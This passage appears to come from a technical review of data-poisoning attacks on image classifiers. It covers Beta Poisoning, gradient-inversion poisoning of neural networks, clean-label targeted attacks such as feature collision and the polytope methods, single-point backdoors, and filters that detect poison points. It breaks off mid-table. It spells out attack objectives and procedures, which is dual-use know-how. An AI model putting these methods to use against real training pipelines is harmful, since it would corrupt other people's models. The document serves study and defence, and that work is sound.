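The paper presents these accuracies only as curves, so making "about as much" much more precise would require rerunning the published code. Chance also limits the precision. If a classifier's true accuracy is 90%, its measured accuracy on 1,000 images will typically be off by about one percentage point, and the average of five such tests by about 0.4. The random choice of training images adds further variation, so two curves a point apart may show equally strong attacks.

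Accuracy on a balanced test set is also unlikely to fall much below 50%. If the attacker puts all the poison points among the fours and labels them "zero", the worst likely outcome is a classifier that labels every test sample "zero", which is still correct for half of them. An accuracy near 50% therefore means that the attack has fully succeeded.

The bilevel attack is designed to find the most harmful point, but it finds only a local maximum. According to Demontis and colleagues, that maximum is worse when the victim's loss is less smooth, as it is with weak regularisation. This may partly explain why Beta Poisoning, which uses a simpler rule, does better than the bilevel attack at C = 100.

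The bilevel attacker maximises the validation loss, but the curves show accuracy. With the hinge loss, one image far on the wrong side of the boundary, with y·f(x) = −9, has a loss of 10. Ten images only just on the wrong side have a total loss of about 10. The two outcomes are therefore about equally good for the bilevel attacker, although the second has ten errors instead of one. The experiments therefore show that Beta Poisoning can match two well-known attacks, but not that it comes close to the most damage an attacker could do.

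Gürsoy and colleagues, a separate group, also attacked linear models and found the attack effective, though its strength depended on the kernel. Gulciftci and Gursoy reran the original code at a poisoning rate of 20%, on the digits 4 and 6 and on aeroplanes and ships. They reported how well their defences recognised the poison points, but not how much accuracy the classifier lost.

### Three classes at once

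Cinà and colleagues also tested Beta Poisoning on two randomly chosen sets of three digits, {3, 7, 5} and {9, 4, 0}, with 400 training images per set and an SVM as the victim. Accuracy fell on both sets, and again fell further with C = 100. They compared the attack only with label flipping, because the bilevel attack on the SVM works only with two classes. From this comparison, they conclude that Beta Poisoning is also effective with three classes.

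With three digits, the same poisoning rate means more poison points relative to genuine images of the target class. For 100 poison points, there are about 133 such images, compared with about 200 with two digits. However, targeting a single class can lower overall accuracy less than it can with two digits. If the classifier misreads every nine but still recognises all the fours and zeros, its accuracy is 67%. To lower it further, the attacker must also disturb the boundary between the other two classes or target more than one class.

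### Computing time

The table gives the average time in seconds to generate enough points for a 20% poisoning rate, which is 100 points for the digits and 75 for the photographs. Cinà and colleagues ran everything on an Intel Xeon E5-2690 v3, a server processor from 2014.

| Classifier and pair | Bilevel, C = 1 | Beta Poisoning, C = 1 | Bilevel, C = 100 | Beta Poisoning, C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
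| SVM, 4 and 0 | 123 | 11.1 | 149 | 11.4 |
| SVM, 9 and 8 | 132 | 11.1 | 168 | 11.3 |
| Logistic regression, 4 and 0 | 261 | 10.7 | 460 | 11.1 |
| Logistic regression, 9 and 8 | 285 | 11.2 | 458 | 11.5 |
| SVM, frog and ship | 116 | 7.0 | 40 | 6.8 |
| SVM, horse and ship | 79 | 6.4 | 47 | 6.5 |
| Logistic regression, frog and ship | 16,851 | 8.9 | 6,386 | 8.8 |
| Logistic regression, horse and ship | 17,789 | 6.7 | 7,030 | 6.6 |

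Beta Poisoning was faster than the bilevel attack every time, by a factor of between 6 and about 2,600. In the most extreme case, the bilevel attack took almost five hours and Beta Poisoning took less than seven seconds.

The times for Beta Poisoning barely vary because the attacker never uses the victim's classifier or its C. For any one pair of classes, the four times in the table come from repeating the same calculation, so the differences between them must be due to the computer or the random draws. The differences are larger for frogs and ships, with 7.0 seconds in one test and 8.9 in another, so the times are rough figures.

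The running time grows in proportion to the number of poison points, and a larger surrogate set or more features should slow each step. One density estimate on CIFAR-10 takes about twice as much arithmetic as one on MNIST (250 samples with 3,072 features, against 500 samples with 784), yet each poison point took about a tenth of a second on both datasets. Perhaps the search needed fewer steps on CIFAR-10, or perhaps most of the time went to other operations. Either way, the times in the table are a poor basis for estimating how long the attack would take on much larger data.

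A bilevel attacker has to retrain the classifier and solve a system of equations at every step, so the computing time depends on the classifier under attack. The time to invert the matrix H grows with the cube of its size, so each poison point against logistic regression should take about 60 times as long on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST. The measured factor is between 83 and 86 for C = 1 and between 19 and 21 for C = 100, so the estimate is right to within an order of magnitude. For the SVM, the size of the system depends on the number of points at the margin, and the time per poison point was no higher on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST at C = 100 and little or no higher at C = 1.

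The effect of C on the bilevel attacks is harder to explain. Cinà and colleagues write that these attacks take less time against strongly regularised classifiers. This holds for the digits, but on the photographs the attacks were about two to three times as fast with C = 100, the weaker regularisation. They note this speed-up but don't explain it. The search may have got stuck sooner, which would also fit the finding that Beta Poisoning compares best with the bilevel attacks when regularisation is weak. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report the number of steps.

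### How much of the gap is necessary

The ratios in the table compare particular programs, and a faster bilevel program was possible even in 2021. An attacker can avoid inverting H by using conjugate gradients. In the test with frogs and ships, the training set has 375 points after the attack, and multiplying H by a vector takes about 2.3 million multiplications. Conjugate gradients need at most about 376 such products, or 0.9 billion multiplications, while inverting H takes about 29 billion. If the inversion took up most of the five hours, this change would have made the bilevel attack up to 30 times as fast. Beta Poisoning would still have been faster, but by a factor closer to 100 than to 2,000.

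The comparison also leaves out the back-gradient method of Muñoz-González and colleagues, which doesn't require inverting H. Since then, Costa and colleagues have attacked logistic regression by optimising all the poison points together. With ordinary local optimisation, their attacks worsened predictions on most of their eight datasets. A fair comparison today would include methods like these.

The time saved matters more to developers than to a determined attacker, who can wait five hours. Developers who want to test how robust their models are must run many attacks, as Cinà points out in the thesis. Attacking logistic regression five times on each of CIFAR-10's 45 pairs of classes would take about 44 days at the bilevel attack's speed for frogs and ships, but 33 minutes with Beta Poisoning. Cinà concedes in the same chapter that attacks can be made this fast only in special circumstances,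 such as when the victim model is linear, and that their practical use is still limited.

### Small samples and raw pixels

CIFAR-10 images are larger than those of MNIST, but the victim classifier was trained on only 300 of them, 2.5% of the 12,000 available for each pair of classes. The 2021 paper still concludes from the CIFAR-10 results that the attack works "even on large datasets".

The size of the training set matters because, as shown earlier, a linear classifier can fit almost any labels when it has more features than training points. With 10,000 training images, it would be unable to fit many of the false labels, and the damage at C = 100 might look more like the damage at C = 1. The effect of regularisation in these experiments could therefore be partly due to the small samples.

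Beta Poisoning was fast enough for a much larger test, unlike the bilevel attacks. At a tenth of a second per point, it would take about four minutes to generate the 2,500 points needed to poison 10,000 images at a rate of 20%, using the same surrogate data. Running that test would have been an easy way to check whether the damage persists at a realistic size.

Another limitation is that the classifiers worked directly on pixel brightness. Developers who want a linear classifier for photographs usually pass each image through a pretrained neural network and use the network's output as the features. Classes are often much better separated in such features, and in the experiments of Suya and colleagues well-separated classes were harder to poison. A pixel-space mixture of 30 frog images is also blurred, and its features may not be close to those of the frogs. To control the features, the attacker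 would have to mix the network's outputs instead and then find an image that produces the result.

Both datasets contain only small images, so the results may not carry over to text, medical records or network traffic. This weakness is common in the field. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), which compares label flipping with backdoors, also relies on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, but it adds a non-linear victim, the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

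### Neural networks

The 2021 paper left non-linear classifiers for future work. A year later, Gürsoy and colleagues found that Beta Poisoning was ineffective against neural networks, including multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest kinds. The other kernels and norms they tried didn't help, and the attack grew weaker as models became more complex.

A neural network that resists Beta Poisoning isn't necessarily safe from other availability attacks. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes earlier attacks that alter training images so that the network learns little from them. An attacker who can only add images can't do this, because the network could still learn from the clean ones.

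Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, found a way to ruin a network by adding images to its training data. They started from a known kind of attack on distributed training, in which many computers share the work. Each computer calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the parameters should change, and sends it to a main program, which averages the gradients and updates the network. A dishonest participant can send any numbers, and a small share of such gradients is enough to wreck the training.

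Someone who can only supply images has less freedom, because the victim computes the gradients. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable numbers, but the gradient of the network in the main experiments has 1.6 million. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore searched for images whose gradients come as close as possible to a malicious one. At each training step, their attacker

1. reads the network's current parameters,
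2. estimates the clean gradients from surrogate data,
3. chooses a malicious gradient,
4. adjusts a few images until their gradients resemble it, keeping every pixel within the normal range, and
5. adds these images to the batch of training images for that step.

They tried three malicious gradients. The simplest is meant to reverse the training. If the clean images have the average gradient g and a share α of the batch is poison with the gradient p, the network follows

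(1 − α)·g + α·p.

To stop training, the attacker must make this sum zero, which requires p = −g·(1 − α)/α. With α = 1%, p must point the opposite way to g and be 99 times as long. A dishonest computer can send such a gradient, but an image with normal brightness values probably can't produce it. In the second attack, the attacker tries to make the sum perpendicular to g, so that the network keeps changing without improving. The third, called "Little is Enough", shifts each number in the average clean gradient by a multiple of its natural variation between images.

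The victim was a small convolutional network that sorted CIFAR-10 images into all ten classes, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy. Bouaziz and colleagues trained it for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and ran each test four times. With plain gradient descent and 1% poison, "Little is Enough" made training break down in three of the four runs, while the other two attacks only slowed training slightly.

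The attack failed to wreck networks trained with Adam, a popular method that rescales each update and so prevents sudden jumps. Without poison, such a network reached its best validation accuracy, 67.1%, after 4 epochs. These are the results with poison, with the epoch of the best accuracy in brackets:

| Share of poison | Reversed gradient | Perpendicular gradient | Little is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
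| 1% | 66.4% (5) | 66.4% (5) | 66.3% (6) |
| 5% | 66.5% (7) | 65.3% (7) | 66.3% (7) |
| 10% | 63.6% (19) | 63.9% (14) | 65.7% (10) |
| 20% | 61.2% (34) | 62.5% (17) | 62.1% (22) |

Even with 20% poison, the network lost no more than about six points of accuracy, but it needed up to eight times as long to reach its best accuracy. That could be expensive for a developer who pays for computing time. Adam does not protect against an attacker who can send gradients directly. In that case, 1% was enough to reduce accuracy to 10%. The network lost so little accuracy because the attacker had to work through images. In a further test on a vision transformer, a different type of network also trained with Adam, two of the three attacks reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, but only with a larger share of poison.

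Bouaziz and colleagues also tested the MultiKrum filter, which keeps gradients close to one another and discards the rest. They set it to tolerate up to 10% poison. When 5% of each batch was poison, the filter kept only about 0.02% of the images made to reverse the gradient but 91% of those made for "Little is Enough", and accuracy dropped sharply. Overall, the filter still made the network more robust. Stopping training early also limited the damage.

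The 1% poison in these experiments isn't comparable with the 20% in the tests of Beta Poisoning. A Beta Poisoning attacker submits one set of points before training and knows nothing about the model, whereas the attacker here sees the network's parameters at every step and makes new images each time. If there were 40,000 clean training images, 1% poison would ordinarily mean about 400 false ones. Over 50 epochs of this attack, it means about 20,000 different ones, each made for a particular training step. Bouaziz and colleagues call this an impractical threat model for now. They leave open whether an attacker could achieve the same with a substitute network and a single submission.

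## Making chosen inputs misclassified

A Beta Poisoning attacker chooses which class to damage. If the target class is four and the poison label is zero, most of the new errors should be fours misclassified as zeros. But the attacker can't target one particular four, and the victim can see the accuracy drop. Some attacks that target a single image also replace the bilevel problem with simple rules about where poison points should lie, and these attacks leave overall accuracy almost unchanged.

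### Errors on a chosen class

Cinà and colleagues did not test whether the errors fall on the target class. Their curves show accuracy over all classes combined, even in the tests with three digits, and Gulciftci and Gursoy's rerun of the attack doesn't show where the errors fall either.

The geometry makes the errors likely to fall unevenly between the two classes. In the example with six samples on a line, three poison points made the SVM misclassify every sample of class A and none of class B. If a test set contains equal numbers of fours and zeros and every zero is still classified correctly, an overall accuracy of p means that the classifier correctly classifies a share 2p − 1 of the fours. At 80% overall accuracy, it misclassifies 40% of the fours. A particular four then has a 40% chance of being misclassified, or more if it lies near the boundary. The attacker can be certain that a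 chosen four will be misclassified only when overall accuracy has fallen to 50%, which makes the classifier useless.

In *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2022), Zhao and Lao set out to make a neural network misclassify one class without affecting the others. They assume the victim already has a trained network and updates it on new data that includes the poison. The attacker takes the same number of images from every class and alters each one to raise the network's score for its true class. If the aim is, for example, to have trucks classified as airplanes, the attacker also alters the truck images to lower their score for "airplane". The attacker then labels the trucks "airplane" and leaves all the other labels correct.

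Like the poison points of Beta Poisoning, the altered trucks are exaggeratedly typical of one class but labelled as another. Zhao and Lao find the trucks using the network's own scores instead of a density estimate. The correctly labelled images, which keep the rest of the network's behaviour unchanged, have no counterpart in Beta Poisoning.

Zhao and Lao tested the attack on CIFAR-10, with poisoned images making up half of the training set, and compared it with two kinds of label flipping. The table shows the drop in accuracy from each attack, in percentage points. The last column averages their figures for the ten classes.

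| Attack | Trucks | Worst-hit other class | Average over all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False labels on images of every class | 18.4 | 32.7 (deer) | 14.9 |
| False labels on trucks only | 8.0 | 2.7 (dogs) | 0.3 |
| Zhao and Lao | 51.1 | 5.3 (deer) | 5.5 |

Flipping only the trucks' labels comes closest to what a Beta Poisoning attacker does. The errors concentrated on the trucks, which supports the expectation for Beta Poisoning, although the victim was a neural network, not a linear classifier. At the 50% poisoning rate, only about 5% of the training set had false labels if the images came equally from all ten classes.

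On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, adding 100 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones lowered accuracy on the chosen class by 62 percentage points. Zhao and Lao found the other classes harder to protect on this dataset. They also designed an attack with the opposite aim, to make the network assign everything to one class. A single poisoned image cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, from 74.9% to 6.7%. But the network trained on that image alone, so this result has the same weakness as those of Yang and colleagues.

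### Adding the chosen image itself

An attacker may want the classifier to misread one particular image of a four as a zero. The density estimate doesn't help here, because an estimate built from a single sample peaks only at that sample, so the best poison point would be a copy of the chosen image labelled "zero". Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that anyone who controls the labels can attack this way, provided the model fits its training data closely enough.

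The earlier model with shared and private features shows how closely the classifier must fit its training data for this to work. The training set has 200 fours and 200 zeros, and each image has a private feature of 0.2. The attacker adds one copy of the chosen four, labelled "zero". With C = 100, the SVM uses the private feature to lower that image's score to −1, so it is classified as a zero, while any other new four keeps a score of 0.99. With C = 1, one copy lowers the score by only 0.04, so the attacker needs about 25 copies, or 6% of the final training set.

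This is simpler than Beta Poisoning and affects other inputs far less. But the attacker must have the exact image in advance, and the attack fails if the developer's staff assign the labels. Most researchers who study targeted attacks therefore look for poison images whose labels seem correct.

### Colliding with the target

Shafahi and colleagues found such images by exploiting transfer learning, in which a developer trains only a new linear classifier on the features from a pretrained network. Two images that look different to a person can have nearly the same features. The attacker starts with an ordinary image x_b, say of a dog, and searches for a poison image x that solves

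minimise ‖φ(x) − φ(x_t)‖² + λ‖x − x_b‖² over x.

φ(x) stands for the features that the network computes from x, and x_t is the target, the image that the attacker wants the classifier to misread, say a fish. The first term moves the poison image towards the fish in feature space. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, and λ sets the balance. A person who sees the result labels it "dog", correctly. The linear classifier must then put a point that lies next to the fish on the dog side of the boundary, and the fish usually ends up there too. This is the feature collision attack mentioned earlier.

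Shafahi and colleagues tested it with InceptionV3, a network trained on ImageNet, and 900 training images each of dogs and fish. They attacked 1,099 test images one at a time, using a single poison image for each, and every attack succeeded. Accuracy on the other images fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and by 0.4 at most. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

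The perfect score depends on the setting. The linear classifier had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit almost any labels. The CIFAR-10 data also has more features than examples, which keeps it linearly separable after Beta Poisoning. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% is not generally achievable. The attacker must also know the victim's pretrained network, but not the training data.

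A single poison image failed when the victim retrained the whole network, because the early layers changed until the poison image no longer resembled the target. Shafahi and colleagues responded with 50 poison images made from different base images, each blended with a faint copy of the target:

0.3·x_t + 0.7·x_b.

This is a linear combination of images, as in Beta Poisoning, but one of the two images is the target. They then applied feature collision to the blends. About 60% of attacks succeeded when the target was a bird and the poison images were dogs. When the targets were aeroplanes and the poison images were frogs, 53% of attacks succeeded on randomly chosen aeroplanes and 70% on the 50 that the network recognised with the least confidence.

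### Surrounding the target

Feature collision often fails if the attacker has to guess which network the victim uses, because a different network computes different features. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) instead used poison images that surround the target in feature space but don't have to lie close to it.

The reason is the same property of weighted averages that lets Beta Poisoning make data inseparable. If a linear classifier labels every poison image "ship", it must also label everything in their convex hull "ship", including a frog whose features lie there. Zhu and colleagues also prove that if the frog's features lie outside the hull, some linear classifier labels all the poison images "ship" and the frog something else.

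In this attack, the clean target is a combination of poison points whose labels look right. Beta Poisoning does the reverse, combining clean samples from the class under attack into a poison point and giving it a different, false label. The coefficients in this attack must also be non-negative and add up to one, whereas Beta Poisoning leaves them unconstrained.

Because the attacker doesn't know the victim's network, the poison images have to surround the target in the feature spaces of several substitute networks at once. With k poison images x_1 to x_k and m substitute networks, the attacker solves

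minimise ½ Σ_i ‖φ_i(x_t) − Σ_j c_ij φ_i(x_j)‖² / ‖φ_i(x_t)‖² over the images x_j and the coefficients c_ij,

where c_ij ≥ 0, the coefficients for each network add up to 1, and no pixel differs from its original value by more than 0.1. The index i runs over the networks and j over the poison images. The objective is zero when the target lies in the hull in every substitute network. Dividing by ‖φ_i(x_t)‖² prevents a network with large feature values from dominating the sum. No step requires training a classifier on the poison, so this attack also avoids the bilevel problem, although the attacker has to train the substitute networks beforehand.

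Zhu and colleagues used 18 substitute networks to alter five ships in a set of 500 CIFAR-10 images (1%), trying to get each of 50 frogs classified as a ship. Against victims that trained only the final linear classifier, feature collision never succeeded more than half the time, while their Convex Polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more in most cases. Convex Polytope almost always failed when the victim retrained the whole network. Surrounding the target in several layers of the substitute networks raised its success rate above 60% for victims with a known type of network, but it still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from those of the substitutes.

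Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that Convex Polytope does nothing to move the target further in once it is just inside the hull. A small difference between the substitute networks and the victim's network can then put it outside again. They fixed every coefficient at 1/k, which pulls the target towards the centre. This also removes the slowest step, finding the coefficients, which took 15 of the roughly 17 hours Convex Polytope needed to make five poison images on a graphics processor.

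Bullseye Polytope was about 12 times as fast against victims that retrain the whole network, and its success rate was 26.75% higher on average. Against victims that train only the linear classifier, it was 11 times as fast and its success rate was 7.44% higher. Aghakhani and colleagues also placed several photographs of the same object at the centre of the hull together. The attack then succeeded on 49.56% of unused photographs of that object, which helps if the attacker can't predict the exact image the victim will see.

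So equal coefficients did better here than optimised ones. The problems are too different for this result to predict how well equal mixtures would work in Beta Poisoning, but it makes that missing comparison more interesting.

All these attacks assume that the victim starts from a pretrained network. The success of a targeted attack appears to depend a lot on the setting. In a benchmark by other researchers, where the victim trained from scratch, Bullseye Polytope succeeded less than 3% of the time on CIFAR-10 but 44% of the time on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

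### Some targets are much easier than others

Success also varies between images in the same setting. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to get 100 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10 misclassified as each of the nine other classes. They used gradient matching, in which the attacker alters correctly labelled images so that training on them changes the network in much the same way as training on the target with a false label. The attacker knew the victim's data, network and training procedure, and altered 1% of the training images. The victim trained from scratch eight times for each attack.

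The attack's average success rate was 78.94%, but few cases were close to that average. It worked every time in 58.67% of cases and less than 40% of the time in 17.44%.

To predict which images are vulnerable, Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data for 40 epochs each and recorded how often a network classified each test image correctly, counting every epoch of every run. An image that networks recognise early and consistently should be hard to attack. For the most consistent aeroplanes the success rate was 47.28%, and for the least consistent 93.83%. They found the same pattern with a frozen pretrained network:

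| Attack | Success on consistently recognised images | Success on inconsistently recognised images |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |

Feature collision looks far weaker here than in the dog and fish experiment. The figures don't contradict each other, because this victim model had ten classes and used a different pretrained network, but a single success rate means little without details of the experiment.

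The gap for victims that train from scratch may be partly artificial. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and false class, the clean network already assigned the image to the false class. Xu and colleagues removed these cases from a later analysis but apparently not from the comparison of aeroplanes. The transfer-learning comparison is more convincing, because it includes only images that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training.

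The measure also works better for finding extreme cases than for ranking ordinary images. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with attack success was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope but only −0.14 for gradient matching. It failed on TinyImageNet, where gradient matching towards one class succeeded on 66% of the consistently recognised images and 25% of the inconsistently recognised ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that networks learn this dataset too poorly for their behaviour during training to be informative.

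Raising the poisoning rate didn't always help against a hard target. In one test on ten hard images, raising it from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%, while attacks on ten easy images succeeded 70% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

### How many labels an attacker must change

For linear classifiers, Gupta and colleagues define robustness as an exact number instead of a success rate. It is the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the labels and also gives the target the class the attacker wants. In one of their examples, changing two labels in a set of handwritten digits is enough for a linear classifier to classify a particular zero as a four. The version of this dataset in their experiments has 1,404 training examples.

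The proof that finding the fewest label changes is NP-complete starts from a known hard problem, which is to find the smallest set of dots that touches every line in a network of dots joined by lines. Each dot becomes a training example with the label −1 and a single feature set to 1. Each line becomes an example labelled +1, with the features of its two dots and one extra feature set to 1. The target has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it classified as −1. In a classifier without a constant b, the extra feature must then have a negative weight. Every line must therefore have at least one dot with a positive weight, and the attacker must change that dot's label. The fewest label changes correspond to the smallest set of dots.

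This argument fails if the classifier has a constant, as theirs does. A classifier that adds up the dot features and subtracts 1.5 gives −0.5 for a dot, 0.5 for a line and −1.5 for the target, so the attacker doesn't need to change anything. The theorem is still true, because finding the flat boundary with the fewest training errors is NP-hard. If the target has a feature that no training example uses, a classifier can give the target any label without adding training errors, and the attacker's problem becomes finding that boundary.

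An exact answer is infeasible to compute for large datasets, so Gupta and colleagues compute bounds. For the lower bound, they split the data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the target with the false label, train a classifier and count the original examples it gets wrong. An attacker who changed those examples' labels would make the data consistent with that classifier. Adding the copies is the same technique as adding the chosen image to the training set, but here it is only a step in the calculation.

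The average upper bound on the 15 datasets ranged from about 1% of the training labels to 31%. The high figures can mislead because the count includes examples that the classifier would get wrong without any attack. A dataset that no linear classifier fits well therefore looks robust even if predictions on it are easy to change. The upper and lower bounds are also far apart. On Fashion-MNIST, with 10,800 training images, the average upper bound was about 1,390 labels and the average lower bound was 0.01.

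Changing the labels also doesn't guarantee success, because the victim's training may pick another classifier. When Gupta and colleagues trained on the altered data, the resulting classifiers gave the target the desired class 98% of the time on Fashion-MNIST but only 17% on the handwritten digits. The example with two labels therefore shows which classifiers are possible, but it is weaker evidence that the attack works in practice.

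### Choosing inputs with a trigger

A backdoor lets the attacker choose, after training, which inputs to affect. In the proof by Peinemann and colleagues, the attacker implants one with a single poison point and doesn't need to see any training data. For a linear classifier, it is enough to know the size of the training set, a limit on the length of the data points, the range of the classifier's scores, and the training method, including its parameter C.

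In tests of the attack on seven datasets, with linear models and neural networks, one poison point was enough in every classification task to make the model give the attacker's answer for every test input with the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same or fell modestly. In another test, the poison point lay along an added feature that was zero in all the clean data. The poisoned and clean linear models then gave the same outputs, to two decimal places, on 100 test inputs.

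The poison points were often shorter than the proof requires. On CIFAR-10 and a spam dataset, they were no longer than the longest clean example. However, the trigger for CIFAR-10 was about four times that length, so adding it to an image could not produce a valid image. Two images with brightness values between 0 and 1 can differ by at most √3072 ≈ 55, which is far less than four times the length of a bright photograph.

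A trigger is also useless if the attacker can't alter the input. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of face recognition at a staffed entrance, where a guard would notice a strange accessory. Feature collision and the polytope attacks work on an unaltered target, but the attacker has to choose that target before training.

### Knowledge, number of points and visibility

One extra error in 1,000 test images lowers a classifier's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, much less than it varies by chance, so the victim will hardly notice. Damage to a whole class is easier to see, especially if the victim measures accuracy separately for each class. The amounts of poison in the table are those used in the main experiments, not the least that each attack needs.

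| Attack | What the attacker must know | Amount of poison | What the victim could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta Poisoning | The features, and similar labelled data | 15–20% of the training set | A clear loss of accuracy, probably in one class |
| Class attack by Zhao and Lao | The network's design and pretrained weights | Half the training images on CIFAR-10 | One class loses about 51 points, the average about 5.5 |
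| Feature collision | The pretrained network | 1 image, or 50 if the whole network retrains | About 0.2 points lost with 1 image |
| Convex Polytope | Similar data for training substitute networks | 5 images in 500 | Little change in accuracy |
| Bullseye Polytope | The data behind the pretrained network, or part of it | Usually 5 images | Little change in accuracy |
| Gradient matching, as tested by Xu and colleagues | The data, network and training procedure | 1% of the training images | One wrong prediction, if the attack works as intended |
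| Label changes, as studied by Gupta and colleagues | The training data, and that the classifier is linear | Upper bounds of 1–31% of labels on average | On census data, a sharp loss of accuracy above the bound |
| Backdoor by Peinemann and colleagues | Size and limits of the data, and the training settings | 1 point | At most a modest loss until the trigger appears |

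## Detecting and removing the crafted points

Beta Poisoning leaves a pattern in the training set that a defender can look for before training. Each poison point is a mixture of many samples, so the poison points resemble one another more than genuine samples do. They also lie near the mean of the target class, although they carry another class's label. Gulciftci and Gursoy built four filters based on these two traits to flag samples for removal.

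In the simplified class from the earlier sections, with D = 8.4 and mixtures of 15 fours, the distance is about 2.2 between two poison points, 6.1 between a poison point and a genuine four, and 8.4 between two genuine fours.

### Samples with unusually close neighbours

The kNN Proximity-Based Defense (KPB) uses only the first trait:

1. Set the number of neighbours to a fixed share of the dataset, 10% by default.
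2. For each sample, find that many nearest samples, whatever their labels.
3. Average the distances to them.
4. Flag the sample if the average is below a threshold τ.

In a set of 400 clean images and 100 poison points, KPB uses 50 neighbours. The 50 nearest neighbours of a poison point are all poison points, so in the simplified class its average distance to them is 2.2. A genuine four also has poison points as its nearest neighbours, but its average distance is 6.1. Any threshold between these two values separates the groups. In the experiments, thresholds between 3 and 5 worked best on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Lower thresholds missed poison points, and higher ones flagged genuine images. These thresholds are for pixels scaled to between 0 and 1, and would have to be 255 times as large on the original scale of 0 to 255.

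A threshold that works at one poisoning rate can fail at another. With only 10 poison points among 400 clean images, KPB uses 41 neighbours. Each poison point's neighbours are then the 9 other poison points and 32 genuine images, which raises its average distance to 5.3, so a threshold of 5 would miss all ten. Ten points would do little damage, but a defender who wants to find them would need a smaller neighbourhood.

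KPB can also wrongly flag naturally similar samples as poison. Gulciftci and Gursoy expect it to work less well on densely packed data. They tested it on the digits 4 and 6. Harder cases might include the digit 1, which people write in much the same way, and photo collections with many near-duplicates.

### Labels that change with distance

The Neighborhood Class Comparison (NCC) looks at the labels around each sample. A poison point's closest neighbours are other poison points labelled "zero", and beyond them lie genuine fours. NCC therefore

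1. finds the n nearest neighbours of a sample and notes their most common label,
2. does the same for the 2n nearest neighbours, and
3. flags the sample if the two labels differ.

This works only for some values of n. Suppose m poison points form a tight cluster surrounded by fours, so that each has m − 1 others close by. The smaller neighbourhood has a "zero" majority if m − 1 is more than half of n, and the larger one has a "four" majority if m − 1 is less than n. Both conditions hold only if n lies between m − 1 and 2(m − 1). Outside that range, NCC doesn't flag the poison point because both neighbourhoods have the same majority: "zero" if n is smaller and "four" if n is larger.

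The default neighbourhood of 10% is too small for the poisoning rate in the experiments. With 400 clean images and 100 poison points, n is 50 and the larger neighbourhood holds 100 samples, 99 of them poison points, so NCC would flag none of the poison. To detect it, NCC would need an n between 20% and 40% of the dataset, so the defender would have to know the amount of poison to within a factor of two.

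The simplified class also suggests why NCC flags so many genuine samples. In that class, the nearest neighbours of every genuine four are the m poison points, at a distance of 6.1, while the other fours are 8.4 away. Its two neighbourhoods therefore have the same majorities as those of a poison point, so NCC flags it too. Real fours often have close lookalikes that prevent this, but an unusually written four may not.

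Gulciftci and Gursoy attribute the false alarms mainly to samples near the boundary between the classes. Their plots show false alarms there, but also in sparse regions, where there are few similar samples, so both explanations may be right. NCC does not use the label of the sample being checked. An untested change that might reduce false alarms in sparse regions is to flag a sample only if its label matches the majority in the smaller neighbourhood. A genuine four labelled "four" would then pass.

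### Distance to the mean of the target class

The other two filters use the second trait. If the poison points are labelled "zero", they make the mean of the samples with that label unreliable. The samples labelled "four" are all genuine, so both filters measure how far each sample labelled "zero" is from the mean of the fours.

The Clustering-Based Defense (CBD) sorts these distances into groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts each value into the group with the nearest average. Suppose six samples labelled "zero" have distances of 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 8.8, 9.1 and 9.6. With two groups, k-means separates the first three from the last three, and CBD flags the group closest to the mean of the fours. CBD chooses the number of groups with the elbow method, which adds groups until another one brings little improvement. The defender doesn't need to set a threshold.

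The Mean Distance Threshold (MDT) flags every sample labelled "zero" that lies within a set distance of the mean of the fours, without any grouping. Thresholds between 5 and 7 worked best on both datasets. With a larger threshold, performance dropped abruptly on MNIST but declined gradually on CIFAR-10. Gulciftci and Gursoy explain that the CIFAR-10 classes overlap more, whereas the two MNIST classes are far apart, so a growing threshold reaches no genuine images of the other class for some time and then reaches many at once.

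The lower end of this range is higher than expected. In the simplified class, poison points lie only 1.5 from the mean, so a threshold of 3 should find them all. In the experiments, thresholds below 5 missed some, so the poison points must have been farther from the mean than the calculation predicts. Yet KPB found them with thresholds from 3 upwards, so they were close to one another. A compact cluster slightly away from the mean would fit both results. Perhaps the attacker's search tends to stop while the mixtures are still too bright or too dark.

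### Results of the four filters

Gulciftci and Gursoy report accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score. Accuracy is the share of all samples, poisoned and genuine, that a filter judges correctly. Precision is the share of flagged samples that really are poison, and recall is the share of poison points that the filter flags. The F1 score combines the last two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

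The results for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are averages over five runs with a stated poisoning rate of 20%. A preliminary test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Each pair of figures in the table gives precision, then recall.

| Filter | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | F1 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPB | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.966 | 0.983 |
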